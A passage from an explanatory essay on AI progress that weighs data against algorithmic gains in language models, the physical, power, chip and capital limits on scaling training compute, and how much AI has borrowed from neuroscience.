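A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised a different doubt, about whether scale dependence would have misled Ho and colleagues. Their data include models that used similar compute in different years. If budgets had grown but methods hadn't improved, later models would have performed no better than earlier ones with the same compute, and the statistical fit should have shown this. That is right in principle, but date and compute rose together so closely in the data that the fit can't separate their effects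 well, and its formula doesn't allow for scale dependence. Agreement with the 22,000× estimate isn't strong confirmation either, because Whitfill showed how uncertain that estimate is.

### Growth that depends on the baseline

Because some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, measured progress can be fast even when no one has invented anything. Suppose a developer uses the same design every year, a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, and only enlarges the training run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the saving relative to an LSTM then grows 63% a year. If the first model needs 1/100 of the compute that an LSTM would need, the models in the next three years need 1/163, 1/266 and 1/433.

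Under the paper's assumption, a dense Transformer, which runs the whole network for every token, needs twice as much compute as the same models at every size. Compared with this baseline, the saving is 2× in both the first and fourth years, so its growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, and in both cases the developer has only bought more computation.

The finding of zero growth against a dense Transformer assumes that the mixture of experts has a constant 2× advantage. If that advantage grows with compute, as the papers cited by Forethought suggest, the same models would show some growth against the dense Transformer too. Either way, a rate measured against a method from 2012 is of very little use for predicting how far next year's best method will improve on this year's, because a developer choosing between methods today doesn't need to compare them with the LSTM.

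Most of the apparent gain disappears when compute is held fixed. Using the paper's first version, Forethought compares a saving of 21,400× along the historical path of growing compute budgets with 155× at a constant 10^18 FLOP. It derives its doubling time of 13 months from the 155× figure. Nearly all of that 155× comes from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

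### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues took their 3× allowance for data from a comparison of datasets rather than running their own experiments. In that comparison, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, but the new dataset it introduced had a claimed gain of 10×.

Those who consider data the main source of the gains point out that model designs have changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. The training material did change, and now includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions similar to what the tests contain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by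 August 2025.

Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. An old invention that helps more in larger training runs can't explain that improvement, which suggests that scale dependence doesn't account for all the software gains. Better data can explain it, but some studies still measured very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

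All of this evidence is circumstantial, and supporters of the data explanation had suggested a direct test in which old and new designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. They chose open model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and public text collections covering the same years. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

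They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because a model's loss is lowest on text that resembles its own training data. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain and the recipe for about one third.

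The savings from recipe and data overlap, so in compute their combined gain falls well short of their product, as it did in the ablations. Multiplying the two gives 44×. When the researchers changed recipe and data at once, they measured a gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years, barely more than data alone. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget, but test scores are a different quantity from compute savings.

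The researchers list many weaknesses in their study. The scores are noisy, and one later recipe did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget. The Pile, a collection that mixes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward ordinary English prose. Other collections would have done better on programming tests. All runs used the same tokeniser and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the study could not measure gains from better tokenisers or longer contexts. The data were mostly different selections from the same web scrapes, with no synthetic or expert-written text, so the 12.0× figure leaves out much of what companies now spend money on.

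They also think measuring progress by compute savings undervalues work on models. Many inventions of the period prevented large training runs from failing, for example by stopping the adjustments to the model from growing out of control. Such an invention saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where runs are stable without it, but may be indispensable at 10^25 FLOP.

Scale also affects the data result, but in the opposite direction. Small models have little capacity and gain a lot from filtering junk out of their training text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether larger models still benefit. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest version kept only 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until the models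 stopped improving or the computing budget ran out.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, while a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign that its results on the unfiltered sample would catch up with those from the four looser filters. Larger models could even learn from documents whose words the team had shuffled; a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, for example, still places "France" near "Paris".

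*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found the same reversal for models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the best 10% of the data helped in short training runs and hurt in long ones, by which point the model had seen each example around 32 times. Both results depend on this repetition, which occurs because a strict filter leaves too little data for a long run. A developer with plenty of fresh data doesn't face the problem yet.

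Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a pool of 240 trillion web tokens may be best left unfiltered from about 10^30 FLOP of training compute, some 2,000 times that of Grok 4. Filtering should therefore still help the largest current models, though probably less than it does at 10^19 FLOP. The 12.0× figure is a fair measure for small models, but the part of it that comes from filtering is likely too high for the largest ones. These experiments don't apply to text that experts or other models write to order, because such text adds information, while filtering removes it.

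Part of the disagreement also depends on how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues measured prediction error on fixed texts. Better training data usually lowers this error only a little, but it can raise test scores a great deal, especially if the data was chosen to resemble the tests. The 6.5× that Gundlach and colleagues leave unexplained is based on prediction error, so a twelvefold saving based on test scores can't simply account for it.

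### Why nanochat costs 600 times less than GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week. At $8 an hour for each chip, that cost about $43,000. Nanochat, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, takes 3 hours and $73 on eight H100 chips to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible breakdown of this 600-fold fall in cost over seven years.

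| Source | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Engineering that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, price-performance growth of 30% a year. The other factors were chosen to be plausible and to multiply to 600, and according to the post, nobody checked them in detail. Even so, they are reasonably close to the results of the later experiment with recipes and text collections. For algorithms, the post's factor of 5 over seven years is equivalent to 1.26× a year, and the experiment measured 1.24×. For data, the post's factor is equivalent to 1.35× a year, and the experiment measured 1.51×.

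The post argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than 10× since 2018. It counts techniques for reading longer texts separately because they made new uses possible and have no obvious equivalent in FLOP. The post also predicts that the engineering gains will run out, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't be shorter than one bit.

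Readers disputed several of the factors. The 2.5× for engineering is the weakest, because utilisation in large training runs has hardly changed. The post replies that engineers had to work hard to keep ever larger clusters busy, but that doesn't show that a three-hour run on eight chips gained 2.5×. Newer chips also suit Transformers better than older ones did, so part of this factor may be due to hardware.

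Another exchange concerned Gopher, the 2021 model that Chinchilla replaced. A reader pointed out that Gopher used roughly a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 but matched their score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. None of the three used distillation, and the reader took the result as evidence of a large gain from technique. The post's author answered that Gopher's developers had 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about 20 times as much as the others had, which could explain the result equally well. Nobody has tested the two explanations. Either way, an older model that needs less compute than newer ones for the same score is a sign of the differences between laboratories that Whitfill warned about.

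Some of the disagreement is about what counts as data and what counts as an algorithm. One reader wanted to count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because a better method produces it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games it played against itself. Similarly, reinforcement learning needs both a working method and a collection of practice tasks, and neither is useful without the other. Data and algorithms are fairly easy to separate for web text but not for reasoning models, where it may not be meaningful to say that one of them caused most of the gain.

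### Experiments that would settle the question

The claim about LSTMs is the easiest to test because doing so doesn't require a frontier budget. If someone trained a well-tuned LSTM with 10^21 FLOP, the fits published by Gundlach and colleagues imply that a retro Transformer would match it with about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. If the gap instead stopped widening where the LSTM measurements end, at about 13×, the Transformer would need about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The two predictions differ by a factor of ten, so the experiment should easily distinguish them.

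A university could afford a fair test. At nanochat's price of about $3 an hour for an H100, 10^21 FLOP costs around $2,000 if the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The total would be higher because an LSTM must process its text in order, which uses the chip less efficiently, and because finding good settings at each size takes many runs. The original study's final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and Epoch AI reports that a shortage of compute kept them small.

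Separating the effect of inventions from that of data would require repeating the grid of recipes and text collections at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP, with synthetic and expert-written data included. If progress comes from many separate inventions, each year's recipe should beat the last by a similar factor at every budget. If it comes from a few scale-dependent changes, most recipes should differ little, and one or two gaps should widen steadily as budgets grow. If data matters most, the newer collections should keep their advantage in the larger runs, whereas the work on filtering predicts that some of it will disappear. The scores should include tests written after the collections were assembled, so that models don't score higher because they trained on the questions.

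It is much harder to identify what progress since 2023 consists of. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably depends on scale, because a model must already succeed some of the time to receive any reward. A test would apply the same training to base models of several sizes, but those models would also differ in data selection and earlier training. The main value of reinforcement learning may also be how well it carries over to unfamiliar tasks, which Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure.

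## Whether conventional hardware can keep scaling

Training compute can keep growing quickly only if chips keep improving, or if companies can make, power and pay for many more of them. Physical limits will eventually stop conventional chips from improving, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Shortages of electricity, memory chips and money could slow growth much sooner.

### The end of Dennard scaling

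Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could shrink transistors and get faster chips that ran no hotter, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. If a new generation makes every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lowers the voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each switches 1.4 times as often. That area then performs 2.8 times as many switches per second. The energy of each switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance times the square of the voltage. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage falls by half, so each switch takes 2.8 times less energy and the total power stays the same.

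The pattern ended because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs a change of 60 millivolts to cut its current tenfold, so lower voltages bring much more leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1,000-nanometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips.) A new transistor shape greatly reduced leakage in the 2010s, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts, and practical designs may need at least 0.5. Dropping to 0.5 volts would only halve the energy of each switch.

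Transistors are also shrinking more slowly. The semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap expects the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates to fall from 48 nm to only 38 nm by 2037. If the other dimension shrinks by the same proportion, a chip of the same size will hold 1.6 times as many transistors, a gain that took less than a year and a half under Moore's law. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the law has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure.

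### How far energy efficiency can still improve

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin (about 27°C), this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 250 million times as much energy for one 16-bit operation, although each operation erases many bits.

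Conventional chips can't get close to Landauer's limit, because a transistor that switched with so little energy would make constant errors. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit from the two main costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They considered 4-bit operations and gave each quantity a range.

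| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | About 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and a tenth switch at once; control circuits add more |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F | The worst case is today's value, which barely changed from 2007 to 2022 |
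| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the gate spacing |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Leakage makes lower voltages impractical |

They assumed one wire per switch. At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, a switch and a wire each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which allows roughly 10^16 operations per joule. When they drew random values from the ranges many times, the typical figure was lower, at 4.7 × 10^15, because the larger of the two energies dominates the total in each draw.

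A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times the circuitry of a 4-bit one, so the limit is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

Some of that headroom is already gone. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the energy efficiency of AI chips improved 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024. Three more years at that rate would leave room for about a 100-fold improvement, and chips would reach the limit around 2045. They would reach it around 2039 at the 1.4× a year that Rahman found for leading chips, or by about 2034 if the headroom was only 40-fold to begin with.

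Much of the remaining improvement could come from simpler designs. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve this number format, that is still about ten times as many as the multiplier needs. But removing the extra circuits would make the chip less flexible.

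The estimate applies to digital chips that keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. In-memory computing avoids the separation, and reversible logic recovers some of the energy, so either could in principle beat the limit.

### Memory, delays and number formats

Memory bandwidth limits chips long before physics does. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) calculates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all takes 0.87 milliseconds. It must repeat this read for every new token, but each read can generate a token for many users at once. With 8,000-token prompts, the rack needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic takes as long as moving data. With fewer users, faster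 arithmetic circuits would hardly help.

According to Stanford course material, GPU memory bandwidth grows 28% a year, while Pilz and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of the chips in leading supercomputers grew 60% a year. This trend has recently reversed for the world's AI chips as a whole. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that their total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year, faster than their total arithmetic speed, at 3.4×. Memory still slows chips down, but these figures suggest the problem is no longer getting worse.

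This problem affects training less because each pass covers millions of tokens, but training has its own limit. A model must finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and each layer of the network must wait for the one before. Adding chips doesn't shorten the time needed to start calculations and exchange results, which Epoch AI estimates at about 400 microseconds per layer for every batch on a very large cluster.

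According to *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), data movement starts to hold back training beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and delays make runs above 2 × 10^31 FLOP impractical. If the largest run grows 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it will pass the first point in late 2027 and the second in early 2032. Larger batches or better networks could postpone both.

Gains from shorter number formats will stop at one bit. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubled the H100's peak speed. Three more halvings would reach one bit, for another eightfold gain if each doubles the speed again. At the past pace of three to four years per format, developers would reach one bit between about 2035 and 2038. They may have to stop earlier, because a one-bit number has only two possible values, which may be too few for training.

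### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that training compute could probably keep growing 4× a year until 2030. That growth would allow a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI identified power as the first constraint and chip production as the second.

| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
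|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

So far, training compute has kept up with the forecast. Growth of 4× a year from the largest runs of 2024 implied about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. Growth of 3× a year from Grok 4 would reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. But no larger run is publicly known. If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow about 4.5× a year from then on to reach the same level by the end of 2030.

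### Electricity

Epoch AI based its power forecast on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training on 16,000 H100s needed 27 MW, including power for cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, longer runs by a factor of 3 and the use of 8-bit numbers by a factor of 2, for a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. In later work with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4–16 GW.

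A single site reached the low end of the forecast four years early. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two planned sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, would then return the computing capacity of the largest data centre to its trend of growing 3.3× a year, with more than 3 million H100-equivalents each by the start of 2028. Epoch AI warns that planned sites are more likely to fall behind schedule than to finish early.

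Power is affordable but slow to get. A gas plant costs about $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years. But at the time of Epoch AI's study, connecting a new plant to the US grid took about five years on average, building a new transmission line took about ten, and electrical transformers could take two years to arrive.

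Executives have since reported the same problem. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that he might have chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked buildings ready for them. In February 2026, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai listed power, land and supply chains among his constraints.

Even so, supply has grown quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 GW of power by 2030. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI was already using tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses. The two figures cover different areas, but they suggest the 2024 forecast was conservative.

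### Packaging and memory chips

To make an AI chip, manufacturers mount a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than processor production did. Epoch AI estimated that H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Epoch expected chip production to grow 30–100% a year.

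On Epoch AI's assumptions, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Since one company can probably obtain only a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025. If this total grows 2.5× a year, as sales of new capacity have since 2024, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. Even at 1.5× a year, it would pass 100 million by the end of 2029. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in all of 2024.

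Demand for AI chips and memory still exceeds supply. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the three big memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their supply for 2026. The price of renting an H100 had risen about 30% since November, although the chip dates from 2022. Tunguz quotes Intel's chief executive as expecting no relief until 2028. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that its customers were asking for more.

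Despite the shortage, chip production is still more than doubling each year. But Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is rising about 10× a year, around three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. The growth in demand raises prices and forces developers to choose between training models and serving users.

### Capital

Spending, the main source of growth in training compute, can't multiply indefinitely. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23%. On those trends, their combined capital spending would exceed their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point by June, but Microsoft wouldn't until 2028.

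The Next Web (2026) reports that forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Companies have responded by raising money elsewhere. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds. All five companies are still profitable, so they can borrow for some time.

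If spending grew 70% a year from $730 billion, it would reach about $6.1 trillion in 2030, a tenth of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year. If it grew only as fast as cash flow, it would reach about $1.7 trillion.

If spending grows 1.7× a year and computation per dollar improves 1.49× a year, companies can buy 2.5× as much new computation each year as the year before, which matches the measured growth in sales. If spending grows 1.23× a year, they can buy only 1.6× to 1.8× as much, depending on which estimate of price-performance is right.

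The leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025. If their compute grew 4× a year while the world's grew 2.5×, a 25% share would become 100% in about three years. Their growth would have to slow well before then, since other companies also need chips.

### When growth is likely to slow

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI itself argued for an earlier slowdown. Because the returns are uncertain, investors prefer to expand in steps and see the results of each before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer. A company can rent GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a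 year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

The delays have been shorter than that so far. When Epoch AI made the argument, it expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it expected the site to be among the world's largest by the start of 2028. It also based its projection on OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2× a year, and now estimates 3×. But the industry has not yet reached the scale at which a single developer's investment requires new chip factories, which is where Epoch AI expected the longest delays.

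Limited funding is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, concludes that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. The cash-flow figures support the claim about funding, although borrowing and higher AI revenue could postpone the date. Epoch AI counters that investing trillions would be worthwhile if AI could replace even a fraction of human labour.

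Growth in training compute could slow soon after 2030 even if Epoch AI's forecast for that year is correct. The power and chips for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP look attainable by about 2030, if companies are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a cluster. Another five years of growth at 4× a year would require a run about 1,000 times larger, and cheaper chips would cover only a small part of that increase.

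### What more efficient chips would change

Chips that use less energy per operation would relieve the shortage of electricity. If efficiency doubled, a company could do twice as much computation with the same grid connection. The financial savings would be relatively small, since Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth of the chip's price. Power will cost more relative to chips if chips keep getting cheaper faster than they get more efficient. On that assumption, Epoch AI expected the cost of supplying power to rise from about 20% of the cost of the chips to 40% by 2030.

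Lower energy use alone would not ease the shortages of packaging and memory. Chips would also have to do more work per package or need less memory. Software can help too. Memory makers' share prices fell briefly when Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs. Chips would have to be cheaper to buy to ease the shortage of capital, whatever their energy use.

Better chips also wouldn't create more human-written text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest known training sets. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which the current trend would reach in 2028. Images and video might allow runs ten times as large. Models could also generate training text, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that this would double the compute a run needs, so cheaper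 computation would help there.

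## Whether neuroscience still supplies ideas that improve AI

If human-written text runs short, a method that learns more from each sentence would be very valuable. Such a method must be possible, because children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue more broadly in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should study the brain because there are countless ways to build a thinking machine, probably very few of them work, and the brain is the one example known to work. If neuroscientists find an existing AI algorithm in the brain, engineers also have a reason to persist with it even when early results are poor.

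### What AI has taken from brain research

The convolutional network, the design behind AlexNet, is the closest example of AI copying a mechanism from the brain. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in particular places. They later described other cells that pool these responses. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with layers modeled on both kinds of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's team trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

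But Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, points out that one of the design's most useful features contradicts the biology. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, so a 5 × 5 filter needs 25 weights, while a separate filter at each of 10,000 positions would need 250,000. In contrast, the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded differed in shape, and the patches they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field.

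Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, has a more tangled history. One of its main algorithms, temporal-difference (TD) learning, corrects a prediction at every step instead of waiting for the final outcome:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V is the reward expected from a situation onwards, r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The learner then adds a fraction of the error δ to V(now). Suppose a light always precedes food worth 1, and the learner corrects half the error each time. The light's value rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and approaches 1. By then the food causes almost no error because the light predicts it. If a tone then precedes the light, the tone gains value too, even without food. Animals show the same effect, which psychologists call second-order conditioning.

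In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine cells behave much like δ, the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning. The cells first respond to an unexpected reward, then, as the animal learns, to the cue that predicts it. They fire less if the predicted reward fails to come. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) says that findings on animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning.

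Gershman's chronology suggests a weaker link between neuroscience and temporal-difference (TD) learning. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments. Only the 1990 model used TD learning, which they had developed in between by analysing the engineering problem. The dopamine findings, which confirmed the algorithm's relevance to the brain, came later still and so could not have inspired it.

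Memory replay is a similar case. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, stored past experiences and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. Hassabis and his DeepMind colleagues trace this method to a theory that the hippocampus, a brain region, records events quickly and replays them during rest so that the cortex can absorb them slowly. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992, three years before the best-known statement of the theory. DeepMind may have revived the technique partly because of neuroscience, but the technique didn't originate there.

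Attention in the brain selects a few places to look at, one after another. Some early AI models similarly took successive "glimpses" of an image, but a Transformer compares many tokens at once and gives each a weight. Even Zador and colleagues, who want much closer ties between neuroscience and AI, describe attention-based networks as only "loosely inspired" by the brain.

| Idea in AI | Related brain research | What crossed over |
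|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Cells in the visual cortex | A mechanism, but not the shared weights |
| TD learning | Conditioning in animals | Loose inspiration; the match with dopamine came later |
| Experience replay | Replay in the hippocampus | Mostly a later resemblance |
| Attention | Visual attention | Loose inspiration |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which holds weights that matter for old tasks near their old values | Synapses that become harder to change after learning | A simplified mechanism |

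### What large language models owe to neuroscience

The largest reduction in compute that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. Hassabis and colleagues see close parallels between LSTMs and earlier networks inspired by neuroscience, so by their account the largest gain came from moving away from a more brain-like design. Zador and colleagues note that Transformers lack recurrence, the feedback loops that brains use to handle sequences. The second-largest reduction, from the Chinchilla rule, came from fitting curves to training runs.

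In a paper published a month after the one that introduced the Transformer, Hassabis and colleagues expected ideas from neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable" for abilities such as learning from a few examples and applying knowledge in new settings. Language models have since improved greatly at both, mostly through larger training runs and better data.

Zador and colleagues concede that neuroscience and AI now exchange ideas far less often than they used to, and that the ideas they do exchange often rest on decades-old findings. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the two fields as only loosely connected. Both groups regard this as a missed opportunity, but it could equally mean that engineers found more useful ideas elsewhere.

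The best counterexample is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, since the field developed alongside research on animal learning. But this influence is old and came mainly from psychology. For new work, Gershman proposes looking for algorithms that engineers invented and neuroscientists then found in the brain, since these are probably on the right track. This would help researchers choose between ideas, but it wouldn't supply new ones.

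### Why learning is the hardest part to copy

Chip designers can copy the brain's spikes and local memory because they know roughly how both work, but nobody knows how the brain adjusts its synapses so that a whole network improves at a task.

Artificial networks learn by backpropagation. The network first calculates an answer and stores the output of every layer. It then compares the answer with the target and passes the error back, one layer at a time. For each unit before the output layer, the error is the sum of the errors in the units it feeds, weighted by the connections to them and scaled by how sensitive the unit's output was to its input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the input it carried and the error of the unit it feeds.

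*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives three reasons researchers have long considered backpropagation implausible in the cortex. Backpropagation requires coordination across the whole network, communication over long distances, and the same weights in both directions, although a synapse passes signals mainly one way.

These requirements also use memory and energy on chips, because every layer must store its outputs until the error returns, and moving the errors takes energy. A local rule changes a connection using only signals available nearby. In a crossbar, the device that stores a weight could in principle adjust itself using the voltages on its own row and column. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists the possible benefits as less traffic between layers, parallel updates to all layers, and lower energy use where communication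 is the bottleneck. These benefits depend on hardware built for local rules.

### Three local rules

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the most local of the main candidates. Neuroscientists have observed it in real synapses, and its standard form is:

Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −B × e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Δw is the change in the connection's strength, and Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's. A and B set the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly it shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows. With A and B at 0.01 and τ at 20 milliseconds, the connection strengthens by 0.006 if the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, and weakens by the same amount if it fires 10 milliseconds after. At a gap of 60 milliseconds, the change is 0.0005.

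The rule strengthens inputs that seem to have helped cause a spike. But it doesn't use any information about whether the network's answer was right, so it can't determine how an early layer should change to reduce an error at the output. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reports that the spiking networks that scale rely on surrogate gradients instead. This method is a form of backpropagation that replaces the spike's sudden jump, which has no usable slope, with a smooth curve.

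Equilibrium propagation gets error information to every connection by letting the network settle twice. It applies to systems that naturally move towards a low-energy state, such as some electrical circuits. The network first settles freely with the input fixed, then settles again while a weak force, β, pulls the output towards the correct answer. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states, divided by β.

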